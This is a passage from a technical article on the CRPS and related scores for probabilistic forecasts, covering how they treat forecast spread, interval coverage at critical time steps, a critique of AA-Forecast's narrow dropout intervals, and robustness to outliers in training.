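If the forecast is a single number $x$, two draws from it are always equal, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error $|x - y|$. The average CRPS of point forecasts is therefore their MAE. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend the score partly because it has the same unit as the outcome and allows direct comparison of a distribution with a single number.

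The table compares four forecasts of the same demand. The third has the correct mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape. Its MAE is calculated from its median and its RMSE from its mean.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 10 | 44.7 | 10 |
| Always 110 | 19 | 43.6 | 19 |
| Normal, mean 110, spread 43.6 | 19 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| 95% on 100, 5% on 300 | 10 | 43.6 | 9.5 |

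Three of these forecasts have the same RMSE, although one describes demand perfectly and the other two put most or all of their probability on amounts that never occur. The CRPS is clearly better for the perfect forecast than for the other two. It differs little between the normal forecast and the single number 110, which shows that a correct spread does little to improve the score if the probability is in the wrong places.

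The distance formula also makes the CRPS easy to compute for an ensemble, with averages over the members replacing the expectations. Small ensembles are at a disadvantage, however, if the average distance between members includes each member's zero distance from itself. A calibrated ensemble of $M$ members then has an expected CRPS $(M+1)/M$ times that of the full distribution, which is 25% higher for four members and 2% higher for 50. Leung and colleagues multiply by $M/(M+1)$ to remove the difference. The estimator that Waghmare and Ziegel give instead averages the distances only over pairs of different members.

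### The CRPS as an average quantile loss

The third form uses the pinball loss, the standard penalty for a quantile forecast. If $Q(\tau)$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\tau$ and $\rho_\tau$ is the pinball loss at that level, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, Q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau.$$

In the demand example, every quantile up to the 95% level is 100 and every higher one is 300. On a peak day, each of the lower quantiles falls short by 200 and has a loss of $200\tau$. Integrating this loss from 0 to 0.95 gives 90.25, and doubling gives 180.5, as before.

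Many models and forecasting competitions produce a list of quantiles instead of a complete distribution. The average pinball loss over evenly spaced quantile levels then approximates half the CRPS. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) notes that training a model on this average is therefore equivalent to training it on the CRPS, apart from the error due to using a finite number of levels.

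The quantile form also helps explain why the score reacts weakly to the tails. The integral weights every level equally, so the levels above 97.5% get only a fortieth of the total weight.

### Distance from the outcome

Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for probability near the outcome. If a forecaster places the 5% on 290 instead of 300, the CRPS on a peak day is 181.5 instead of 180.5, which is almost full credit. The log score is infinite, the same as for a forecaster who expects no peaks.

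The CRPS needs no density, so it also works for quantities such as rainfall, which is exactly zero on many days. When outcomes can take only certain recorded values, a forecaster can improve the log score of a density forecast by putting tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty. Such spikes hardly change the CRPS because they contain little probability.

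### Normal forecasts

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the integral has an exact solution. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left\{z\,[2\Phi(z) - 1] + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\}.$$

The table applies it to a standard normal forecast. The log scores here and below leave out the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi \approx 0.92$, which is the same for every normal forecast.

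| Outcome | Squared error | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.44 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.44 | 50 |

For a normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, the CRPS is very nearly the absolute error minus $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ when the outcome is far from the forecast mean, so it grows linearly with the error. The log score grows with the squared error divided by the forecast variance.

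If a normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ is correct, the mean distance between two draws is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and the expected CRPS is half of that, $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564\sigma$. The RMSE of the forecast mean is $\sigma$, so for calibrated normal forecasts of constant spread, the CRPS is about 0.56 times the RMSE. A much higher ratio in a table of results is reason to suspect that the predictive distributions are biased, badly scaled or the wrong shape.

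The ratio of CRPS to RMSE can be lower simply because the spread changes from day to day. Suppose the spread is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the others, and the forecaster always knows which. The average CRPS is 0.564 times the average spread of 1, but the RMSE is $\sqrt{(0.25 + 2.25)/2} = 1.118$, so the ratio falls to 0.50. In general, Leung and colleagues show that the ratio is divided by $\sqrt{1+h}$, where $h$ is the variance of the spread divided by its squared mean.

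They use the RMSE of the individual ensemble members, which includes the spread of the ensemble as well as the error of its mean, so their ratio of CRPS to RMSE is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40. They tested this relationship on simulated two-dimensional turbulence, using four-member ensembles that were set up to be calibrated and started from 30 dates. It held approximately even though the distributions were not normal.

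In the same example, adjusting the spread to the day improves the CRPS only a little. A forecaster who issues a spread of 1 every day has an expected CRPS of 0.601, which is 6.5% worse than that of a forecaster who knows the right spread. Yet on volatile days, the constant-spread forecaster's 95% intervals cover just 81% of outcomes. Both forecasters have the same RMSE. In a presentation on ensemble weather forecasts, Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) describe the sensitivity of the CRPS to day-to-day variations in spread as "rather weak".

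### A forecast that is too wide

In the previous section, a single value of 10 among 100 raised the estimated spread from 1 to 1.41. Suppose that a forecaster issues a normal forecast with this spread and mean 0, and that the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The difference between a draw from the forecast and an outcome is normal with variance $1+\sigma^2$, so the expected CRPS is

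$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\sigma^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The expected CRPS is 0.564 for the correct spread of 1 and 0.583 for the widened forecast, an increase of 3.4% for intervals that are 41% too wide. The RMSE stays at 1, and the log score rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

Now suppose some outcomes equal 5. On these, the CRPS is 4.44 for the narrow forecast and 4.21 for the wide one, so the wide forecast scores 0.23 better on each extreme and 0.019 worse on each ordinary outcome. Its average CRPS is better once extremes exceed about 8% of cases. On the log score, it does 5.85 better on each extreme and 0.094 worse on each ordinary outcome, so its average is better once extremes exceed about 1.6% of cases.

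The two scores disagree more when the extremes are further out. If the extremes equal 10 instead of 5, the wide forecast has the better log score once they make up only 0.4% of cases, but they must still make up about 8% for it to have the better CRPS. This is because the CRPS of a distant outcome is its distance from the forecast mean minus $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so extra spread reduces it by a fixed amount, here $0.41/\sqrt{\pi} = 0.23$, whether the extreme is at 5 or at 50.

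If a value of 10 occurs in 1% of cases, the forecast that ignores it has a better (lower) expected CRPS than the widened one (0.653 against 0.670) but a worse log score (1.00 against 0.84). The forecast that matches the true distribution, with 1% of the probability at 10 and the rest standard normal, has the lowest expected CRPS, 0.652. That is only about 0.1% below the score of the forecast that ignores the extremes, and the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise in a real test set. These scores don't show how much spread a model learns when it trains on the CRPS with such mixed data.

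### Errors in the centre

The CRPS responds more strongly to a wrong mean than to a wrong spread. For a standard normal outcome, a forecast whose mean is off by 0.5 has an expected CRPS of 0.634, which is 12% above the best possible, and its RMSE is also 12% higher. If the mean is right but the spread is 1.5 instead of 1, the CRPS rises by only 5% and the RMSE does not change.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) encountered this difference when it upgraded its forecasting system. The CRPS for temperature at high altitude over the tropics worsened by several percent, and the reason was unclear. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden approximated the CRPS with a formula for normal distributions that depends only on the error variance of the ensemble mean, the ratio of spread to error, and the bias. According to this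 formula, a change in bias of less than 0.1 °C accounted for 86% of the deterioration, a larger error variance for 14%, and changes in spread for less than 0.1%.

The CRPS can also reward extra spread that compensates for a bias. If the forecast mean is off by 0.5 in the example above, the expected CRPS is lowest when the spread is about 1.12 instead of 1. This is reasonable for people who use the forecast as it is, since the larger spread reflects the errors that actually occur. But users who correct the bias themselves get distributions that are too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden therefore recommend that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when adjusting an ensemble's spread.

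### Too narrow or too wide

Proper scores penalize some errors more than others. The table shows the expected scores when the outcome is standard normal and the forecast is normal with the correct mean.

| Spread of the forecast | RMSE | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.564 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.610 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.82 |
| 0 (a point forecast) | 1 | 0.798 | infinite |

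An analyst choosing between a forecast that is twice as wide as it should be and one that is half as wide will pick the narrow, overconfident one by the CRPS and the wide, vague one by the log score.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that this asymmetry in the CRPS holds for any distribution with a finite mean, not only the normal. A forecast that stretches the true distribution by some factor always has a higher expected CRPS than one that shrinks it by the same factor.

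Their proof uses the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, $\int (F-G)^2$, which is the excess of the expected score over the best possible one. Swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change this gap, and doubling the scale of both distributions doubles it, because it is measured in the units of the outcome. A forecast with spread 2 for a truth with spread 1 therefore has the same excess as a forecast with spread 1 for a truth with spread 2. The latter has twice the excess of a forecast with spread 0.5 for a truth with spread 1, so doubling the spread gives exactly twice the excess of halving it. In the table, the excesses are 0.046 for the halved spread and 0.092 for the doubled one. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, a simple skewed case, they are 0.083 and 0.167.

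Whether the CRPS favours narrow or wide forecasts depends on how errors in the spread are compared. Buchweitz and colleagues compare them as factors, such as half and double the true spread, and the CRPS then favours the narrow forecast. If the spreads are instead 0.5 and 1.5, equally far from a true spread of 1, the CRPS is 0.610 for the narrow forecast and 0.592 for the wide one, so it favours the wide one. Factors are the more natural choice because a spread cannot fall below zero, but the claim that the CRPS favours narrow forecasts is incomplete without specifying that errors are compared this way.

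The CRPS also does not show in which direction a forecast is wrong. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that forecasts get the same expected CRPS if their cumulative distributions have the same total squared difference from the true one. A normal forecast with half the correct spread has the same expected CRPS as one with 1.66 times the correct spread. A point forecast, which claims complete certainty, scores the same as a normal forecast with 2.83 times the correct spread. An evaluator needs coverage or a similar check to tell these forecasts apart.

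For the log score the direction depends on the type of distribution. Its excess for a normal forecast with $r$ times the correct spread is

$$\log r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

When $r$ is small, the middle term grows very fast, because outcomes often fall where the forecast density is nearly zero. When $r$ is large, the excess grows only logarithmically. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the log score also favours the wide forecast for exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. The log score's penalties are symmetric for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and it favours the narrow forecast for the inverse gamma distribution.

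### The asymmetry in real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three sets of real forecasts. The first came from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked ten leading forecasters by the log score and by the CRPS. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher on the log score than on the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked an average of 1.75 places higher on the CRPS than on the log score, and again none ranked lower.

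A second comparison used the 50 best teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, who had forecast nine quantiles of retail sales for many products. Again the log score tended to favour teams with wide forecasts, while the CRPS tended to favour teams with narrow ones. For both datasets, the researchers had to convert quantiles into complete densities before they could calculate the log score, so the log scores depend partly on that conversion.

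The third test used summer temperature maxima from 30 climate models at 3,055 grid points. The team first corrected the mean of each model's distribution. Where the distribution was too wide by some factor, replacing it with one too narrow by the same factor lowered the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, the opposite change lowered the average excess log score for all 30.

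These results show that the asymmetry is large enough to change rankings in practice. Which ranking is better depends on whether overconfident or vague forecasts harm users more. A hospital that plans beds for the worst plausible week would probably prefer the wide forecasts.

### Reporting a spread under uncertainty

Buchweitz and colleagues show that, when the CRPS is the score, a forecaster who is unsure of the spread should sometimes raise it rather than lower it. In their setting, the forecaster knows the past spread, and the future spread is equally likely to be higher or lower by the same factor. For an exponential distribution, the best exponential forecast then has a larger scale than in the past, under both the CRPS and the log score.

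The normal case gives the same result. Suppose the true spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and the forecaster must issue a single normal distribution with the correct mean. The geometric mean of the two spreads is 1. The expected CRPS is lowest at a forecast spread of about 1.15, and the expected log score is lowest at about 1.46. Here the truth varies, whereas it was fixed in the earlier comparison of different forecasts. Because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome, the state with large errors counts for more in the average, which pulls the best forecast towards the larger spread.

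This is consistent with propriety. The forecaster believes in an equal mixture of two normal distributions, and reporting that mixture would give the best expected score. A wider spread helps only because the forecaster has to choose a single normal distribution, as in many standard models.

Using the best spread instead of a spread of 1 reduces the expected CRPS by only 0.3%, from 0.774 to 0.772, but reduces the log score from 1.06 to 0.88. The log score therefore gives a forecaster a strong reason to widen the distribution after a shock, when nobody knows whether volatility will persist, while the CRPS gives little reason to do so.

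## Does a narrower forecast at critical time steps mean a better one?

A narrower forecast is better only if outcomes still fall inside its intervals as often as the forecaster stated. This is hardest at critical time steps, when an extreme event or anomaly is present or an error is especially harmful. AA-Forecast, a neural network method from 2022, chose the narrowest forecast available at every step. Its accuracy scores improved, but its intervals were probably far too narrow.

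### How AA-Forecast marked critical steps

*AA-Forecast* (Farhangi, Bian and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for forecasting series disturbed by hurricanes and pandemics. The method splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a residual, which multiply to give the observed value. In a month that follows the trend and season exactly, the residual is 1. The method flags the 5% of time steps whose residuals are farthest from the median as anomalies. A time step is critical if the method flags it or if it has a label for a known event, such as a hurricane's category or a state order closing businesses.

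Farhangi and colleagues took the 5% from the usual threshold for statistical significance, but their rule ranks time steps rather than testing significance, so it flags one step in 20 in any series, however calm. They also list only 102 anomalous points among 9,876 hurricane observations, about 1%, and don't explain why this differs from 5%.

The forecasts come from a recurrent neural network, which reads the last 12 steps in order and keeps a running summary of them. At ordinary steps the model uses this summary directly. At critical steps it uses a weighted average of the summaries from critical steps, with weights learned in training. A forecast made during a hurricane can therefore use information from earlier hurricanes as well as from the calm months just before.

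### Choosing the smallest spread

AA-Forecast gets its spread from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during forecasting, so repeated runs give slightly different forecasts. Their mean is the point forecast and their standard deviation (SD) is the spread.

Most users fix the dropout rate in advance. AA-Forecast tries nine rates, from 10% to 90%, at every time step and keeps the one whose runs have the smallest SD. This choice doesn't use the outcome, so it works in live forecasting but can't check whether the forecast is good.

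Farhangi and colleagues excluded a rate of zero, at which all runs agree and the SD is zero. Otherwise, the procedure would always choose that rate and produce a single-number forecast. The SD is not a proper score, because forecasters can always improve it by reporting less uncertainty than they believe there is.

### What improved

In the main test, each model trained on the first 80% of the data and was scored on the rest. The hurricane data are monthly tourism sales in Florida counties from 2003 to 2020. The table compares the version of AA-Forecast built on a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, with TSE-SC, a transformer that was the strongest baseline on CRPS and RMSE. The last column is the SD divided by the RMSE.

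| Data | Model | CRPS | RMSE | SD | SD / RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane sales | TSE-SC | 0.384 | 0.423 | 0.092 | 0.22 |
| Hurricane sales | AA-Forecast | 0.216 | 0.253 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| Electricity use | TSE-SC | 0.583 | 0.983 | 0.146 | 0.15 |
| Electricity use | AA-Forecast | 0.493 | 0.894 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| Covid-19 employment | TSE-SC | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Covid-19 employment | AA-Forecast | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

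On hurricane sales, the CRPS fell by 44% and the RMSE by 40%. Since the RMSE ignores spread, these gains must come largely from better means. On the employment data, AA-Forecast had less than half the spread of TSE-SC but slightly worse scores.

Farhangi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, testing on ten counties that the model had not seen in training. With a three-month input window, fixing the dropout rate instead of optimising it raised the SD from 0.064 to 0.088, the CRPS from 0.348 to 0.429 and the RMSE from 0.385 to 0.466. Choosing the narrowest forecast therefore helped in this experiment, probably because the dropout rate changes the mean of the runs as well as their spread, and a rate at which the runs agree may also give a better mean. The CRPS and RMSE both improved by 0.081, which fits this explanation. The experiments did not include a forecast with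 the new means and a spread widened to match past errors, which would have shown whether the narrowness itself helped.

All of these scores are averages over ordinary and critical steps together. Only 88 of the 9,876 observations are labeled as hurricanes, so the averages are a poor measure of performance during hurricanes. The evidence for critical steps consists of plots of individual events, such as hurricanes Wilma and Irma.

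### Signs that the intervals were too narrow

In a calibrated forecast, the spread should be about as large as the typical error. On hurricane sales, AA-Forecast's spread was a fifth of its RMSE. If the errors were normal with constant variance, its 95% intervals would have covered about 31% of outcomes.

This is an inference from the table, and the SD column is hard to interpret. Farhangi and colleagues list an SD of 0.102 for one baseline, AE-LSTM, but describe its prediction as deterministic, which means it has no spread. ARIMA normally bases its intervals on the size of its past errors, but its SD is only 13% of its RMSE. The column may therefore measure something narrower than the full predictive spread. Coverage would also be higher than 31% if a few very large errors dominate the RMSE, though the misses would then probably fall at the critical steps.

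There is also a theoretical reason to expect narrow intervals. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), which introduced Monte Carlo dropout, gives the predictive variance as the sum of two parts:

$$\text{predictive variance} \approx \text{variance across dropout runs} + \text{noise variance}.$$

A forecast's full spread combines uncertainty about the network's weights with variation in the outcome that no weights could predict. AA-Forecast's spread includes only the first. If the runs differ by 2 kWh for a household whose daily use varies unpredictably by 10 kWh, the full spread is $\sqrt{2^2+10^2} \approx 10.2$ kWh, but AA-Forecast would report 2 kWh.

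*Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) tested 95% prediction intervals for daily trips in eight North American cities. The intervals covered 78% of outcomes with dropout in the prediction network alone, 91% with dropout also in the part that encodes the recent past, and 95% after adding a noise term estimated from errors on held-out data. The same model was a baseline for AA-Forecast, but its spread there was only 16% of its RMSE, so that comparison may have left out the noise term.

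In *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025), 90% intervals from dropout alone covered between 19% and 60% of outcomes across 12 datasets and three networks. But in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026), 95% dropout intervals covered 93.2% of hourly energy readings and widened around an unfamiliar surge. Dropout intervals can be adequate, but only checking them against outcomes can show whether they are.

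Farhangi and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast with the least uncertainty is not necessarily accurate. Neither their original paper nor the journal version, *AA-forecast* (Farhangi, Bian and colleagues, 2023), reports interval coverage in its main text.

### The spread-skill ratio

Weather forecasters routinely compare spread with error. For an ensemble of $M$ members, *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, defines

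$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}},$$

where the spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance. The first factor is needed because the mean of a finite ensemble is itself uncertain. If the members and the outcome come from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome varies around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2$ and the ensemble mean with variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(M+1)/M$. The factor is 1.12 for four members and 1.01 for 50.

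A calibrated ensemble should have a ratio near 1, and a lower ratio usually means too little spread. *HRRRCast* (2025), a paper on a regional weather model, reports an average ratio of 0.6 and treats it as a defect to correct. With ten or more dropout runs, correcting for the number of runs would leave AA-Forecast's ratio on hurricane sales at no more than 0.21.

The ratio of spread to error can mislead, however. Bias increases the error, so a forecast with the correct spread of 1 and a bias of 1 has a ratio of 0.71. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that calibration can require less spread even when the ratio is below 1. Suppose the outcome is noise with variance 1, the forecast mean varies independently of it with variance 1, and the forecast spread is 1.2. The error is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ and the ratio is 0.85, but the correct forecast has a constant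 mean and a spread of 1.

Forecasts can also be bad at critical steps when the ratio of spread to RMSE is perfect. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the remaining, critical days, and the forecaster issues a spread of 1.48 every day. Spread and RMSE then match, and the 95% intervals cover about 97% of all outcomes but only 44% of those on critical days. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for weather models, calls the ratio only a first-order test of calibration.

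### Coverage at critical steps

AA-Forecast needed to report interval coverage separately for critical steps, along with the average width. If the test period contained its proportional share of the 88 hurricane labels, it had about 18. Calibrated 95% intervals would miss about one of these, while intervals with 31% coverage would miss about 12. Counties hit by the same hurricane are not independent cases, but a difference that large would probably still show.

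The interval score that Ebrahim and colleagues used combines width and coverage, and it is proper. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes it under the name Winkler score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with allowed miss rate $\alpha$, it is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The interval score for a 95% interval adds a penalty of 40 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, the expected score is 4.7 if the forecast has the correct spread and 19.4 if its spread is 0.2. CRPS rises only from 0.56 to 0.70, so overconfidence shows far more clearly in the interval score.

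Coverage at critical steps is meaningful only if the choice of steps does not depend on the outcomes. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting*, forecast the output of 20 wind turbines 10 to 60 minutes ahead. Their 80% intervals covered 85% to 88% of all outcomes but only 46% to 47% during ramps, although the intervals were about twice as wide there. They defined ramps as the largest 10% of changes that actually occurred in the test set, and this definition causes part of the drop in coverage. If changes were unpredictable and normally distributed with constant variance, even 80% intervals from the true distribution would miss all of the largest 10%.

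### How later event-aware forecasters were judged

More recent methods use events to shape the forecast without aiming for a small spread. *EventTSF* (Ge, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a generative model text descriptions of events, including ones known in advance such as holidays and planned promotions. Its average gains over 12 baselines were 41.3% on probabilistic measures (CRPS and a quantile loss) and 27.5% on point measures (MAE and RMSE), but these averages do not separate event days from other days.

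*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) isolates critical time steps by reporting errors separately for four holiday periods within a 126-day forecast. Its system uses language models to revise forecasts around holidays. The system had the lowest error in all four periods, but its MAE over the full forecast was slightly worse than Prophet's (185.7 against 182.9). The calendar determines the holiday periods, so their selection does not depend on the outcomes. However, the evaluation uses only MAE and percentage error, so it does not assess prediction intervals.

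*Extreme Adaptive Transformer for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) marks a time step as extreme when its outlier score passes a percentile cut-off, much as AA-Forecast did. It tested cut-offs from the 50th to the 90th percentile. Stricter cut-offs generally lowered the three-day RMSE, until some datasets had too few extreme steps to learn from. This supports labelling steps selectively, but RMSE does not measure whether the forecast spread at those steps was right.

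Evaluations of forecast spread have also become more complete. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026), on forecasts whose uncertainty changes over time, reports CRPS along with the coverage and width of 95% intervals.

*DeepLévy* (2026), which presents a heavy-tailed forecaster for volatile series, reports the CRPS, the coverage of individual quantiles and a tail version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds below the forecast's 10% quantile or above its 90% quantile. If these limits come from the forecast being scored, as the formula implies, a forecaster can improve the tail score by exaggerating the spread, which moves the limits away from most outcomes. For a standard normal outcome, a normal forecast twice as wide as the correct one has a better expected tail score (0.013 against 0.090). The ordinary CRPS and the quantile coverage would both reveal the exaggeration.

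## Does training on the CRPS keep outliers from widening a forecast?

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its average score on past data is as low as possible. If a few of the data points are distant outliers, a normal forecast trained on the log score becomes much wider, while one trained on the CRPS hardly changes. This helps when the outliers are errors or one-off events, but if they are extremes that will recur, the forecast gives them too little probability.

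### The spread that each score selects

Suppose a model issues a normal forecast with mean 0 and has only the spread $s$ to learn. A share $1-p$ of the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the remaining share $p$ lie at a distance $D$ from the mean, far outside the rest. Training on the log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard method in statistics. Without its constant, the expected log score is

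$$\log s + \frac{(1-p) + pD^2}{2s^2},$$

which is lowest at $s^2 = (1-p) + pD^2$. The variance therefore grows with the square of the outliers' distance. With 1% of outcomes at 10, the spread is 1.41, the same widening as in the earlier sample of 100 values.

For the CRPS, a distant outlier costs $D - s/\sqrt{\pi}$, and the expected score on the ordinary outcomes is the formula for a forecast that is too wide. The average over both is

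$$(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}} + pD - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The distance $D$ appears only in the term $pD$, which does not depend on $s$, so it has no effect on the best spread. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)}.$$

With 1% outliers, $s$ is about 1.02. For small outlier shares $p$, $s$ is close to $1 + 2p$, so each additional percentage point of outliers widens the forecast by about 2%.

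| Share of outliers | Log score, outliers at 10 | Log score, outliers at 50 | CRPS, outliers at 10 | CRPS, outliers at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.41 | 5.10 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 2.44 | 11.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 3.30 | 15.8 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 20% | 4.56 | 22.4 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 30% | 5.54 | 27.4 | 4.5 | 18.6 |

The last row differs because the equation has no solution there. Its left side is always below 1, and its right side reaches 1 when $p$ is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%. Above that share, widening the forecast keeps improving the average CRPS until the spread is comparable to the outliers' distance, so the best spread again depends on that distance.

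If the model also learns the mean, and 1% of outcomes are outliers at 10, all on the same side, training on the log score moves the mean to 0.10. Training on the CRPS moves it to about 0.02, and again it makes no difference how far away the outliers are.

### Why an outlier with a huge CRPS has little influence

The CRPS still grows linearly with an outlier's distance, so a single outcome of 1,000 could dominate a test set's average score. It seems odd that the same value would barely affect training.

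Training responds to how much the score changes when a parameter changes, and the size of the score itself is irrelevant. For an outcome $y$, the derivatives with respect to the spread are

$$\text{CRPS: } 2\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{y}{s}\right) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}, \qquad \text{log score: } \frac{1}{s} - \frac{y^2}{s^3}.$$

At $s = 1$ and $y = 10$, the derivative is −0.56 for the CRPS and −99 for the log score. At $y = 1{,}000$, it is still −0.56 for the CRPS but about −1,000,000 for the log score. For an outcome exactly at the mean, the CRPS derivative is +0.23, so two or three central outcomes cancel one outlier, however distant. Similarly, moving the largest of 100 values further out raises the mean absolute error but doesn't change the median, which is the best point forecast under that error.

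Statisticians describe this with the influence function, which measures how far a small amount of contamination at a given value shifts an estimate. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2024) gives its formula for training on proper scores, which depends on the score's derivatives. The paper nevertheless classes the CRPS as non-robust because the score itself is unbounded. That reasoning fails for the normal forecast above, where the derivative is bounded. The conclusion may still hold for the paper's own models, which predict each location from its neighbours, because an outlier at one location also distorts the predictions for nearby ones.

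Their simulations gave the same ranking of the two scores. They generated ten random fields of 435 points each and added an outlier at one point, either in five of the fields or in all ten. The estimates moved further from the true values as the outliers increased, most of all under likelihood and the log score. A modified CRPS that ignores distances beyond a cut-off was the most robust.

This robustness comes with less precise estimates when the data have no outliers. For a normal forecast, training on the CRPS then needs about 24% more data than maximum likelihood to estimate the spread equally well. The loss of precision was much larger in the spatial simulations, where the theoretical standard deviation of one parameter estimate was 0.44 with maximum likelihood and 2.2 with the CRPS. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) found that CRPS estimates were about half as efficient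 as maximum likelihood in a simple model of joint extremes.

### Likelihood and CRPS training on real data

Weather forecasters adopted CRPS training for this reason. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues corrected a five-member ensemble of 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest of North America in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005). Their forecast is a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted average of the members and whose variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance. They estimated the coefficients on the latest 40 days, once by maximum likelihood and once by minimising the CRPS, and compared the resulting two-thirds prediction intervals.

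| Quantity | Training | Coverage (target 66.7%) | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | Likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Sea-level pressure | CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 | 2.326 |
| Surface temperature | Likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Surface temperature | CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 | 2.487 |

CRPS training made the temperature intervals 8% narrower than likelihood training did and brought their coverage closer to the target. It also gave a slightly better log score on new data, although likelihood training minimises that score on the training data. But the gains in the CRPS and the log score are tiny, and a two-thirds interval is a weak test of the tails.

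*Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of training on temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe. In 24-hour forecasts for an Alpine site, both gave normal distributions that were too wide in the middle. CRPS training reduced this problem, but too many outcomes then fell near the 5% and 95% quantiles of the forecasts. With a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution instead of the normal, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same forecasts, and both were much better calibrated.

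If the family of distributions includes the true one, training on either score will find it with enough data. A large difference between the two fits is therefore a sign that the family is wrong, as Gebetsberger and colleagues point out. An analyst can check for this by training the same model both ways. If the spreads differ markedly, a better-shaped distribution will probably help more than choosing between the two losses.

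### MVG-CRPS and later comparisons

Neural networks that forecast several related series at once often issue a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each series and a matrix of their variances and correlations. Most of these networks train on the log score. *MVG-CRPS* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) proposed a replacement loss that handles outliers better. It rotates the forecast errors into uncorrelated components, divides each component by its forecast standard deviation, and applies the CRPS formula for a standard normal. It then multiplies each result by that standard deviation and sums the products.

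The loss is strictly proper for multivariate normal distributions. Unlike the energy score, the usual extension of the CRPS to several variables, it doesn't require simulated draws. Zheng and Sun tested it with a recurrent network, a Transformer and a simpler feed-forward network, and report better accuracy, robustness and uncertainty estimates on real datasets.

With several series, the bound on an outlier's influence still holds for the spread of each component, but not for the rotation, which the network also learns. Turning the axes towards a distant outlier lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the outlier's distance, so a single bad reading can still distort the estimated correlations. Under the log score, the corresponding effect grows with the square of the distance.

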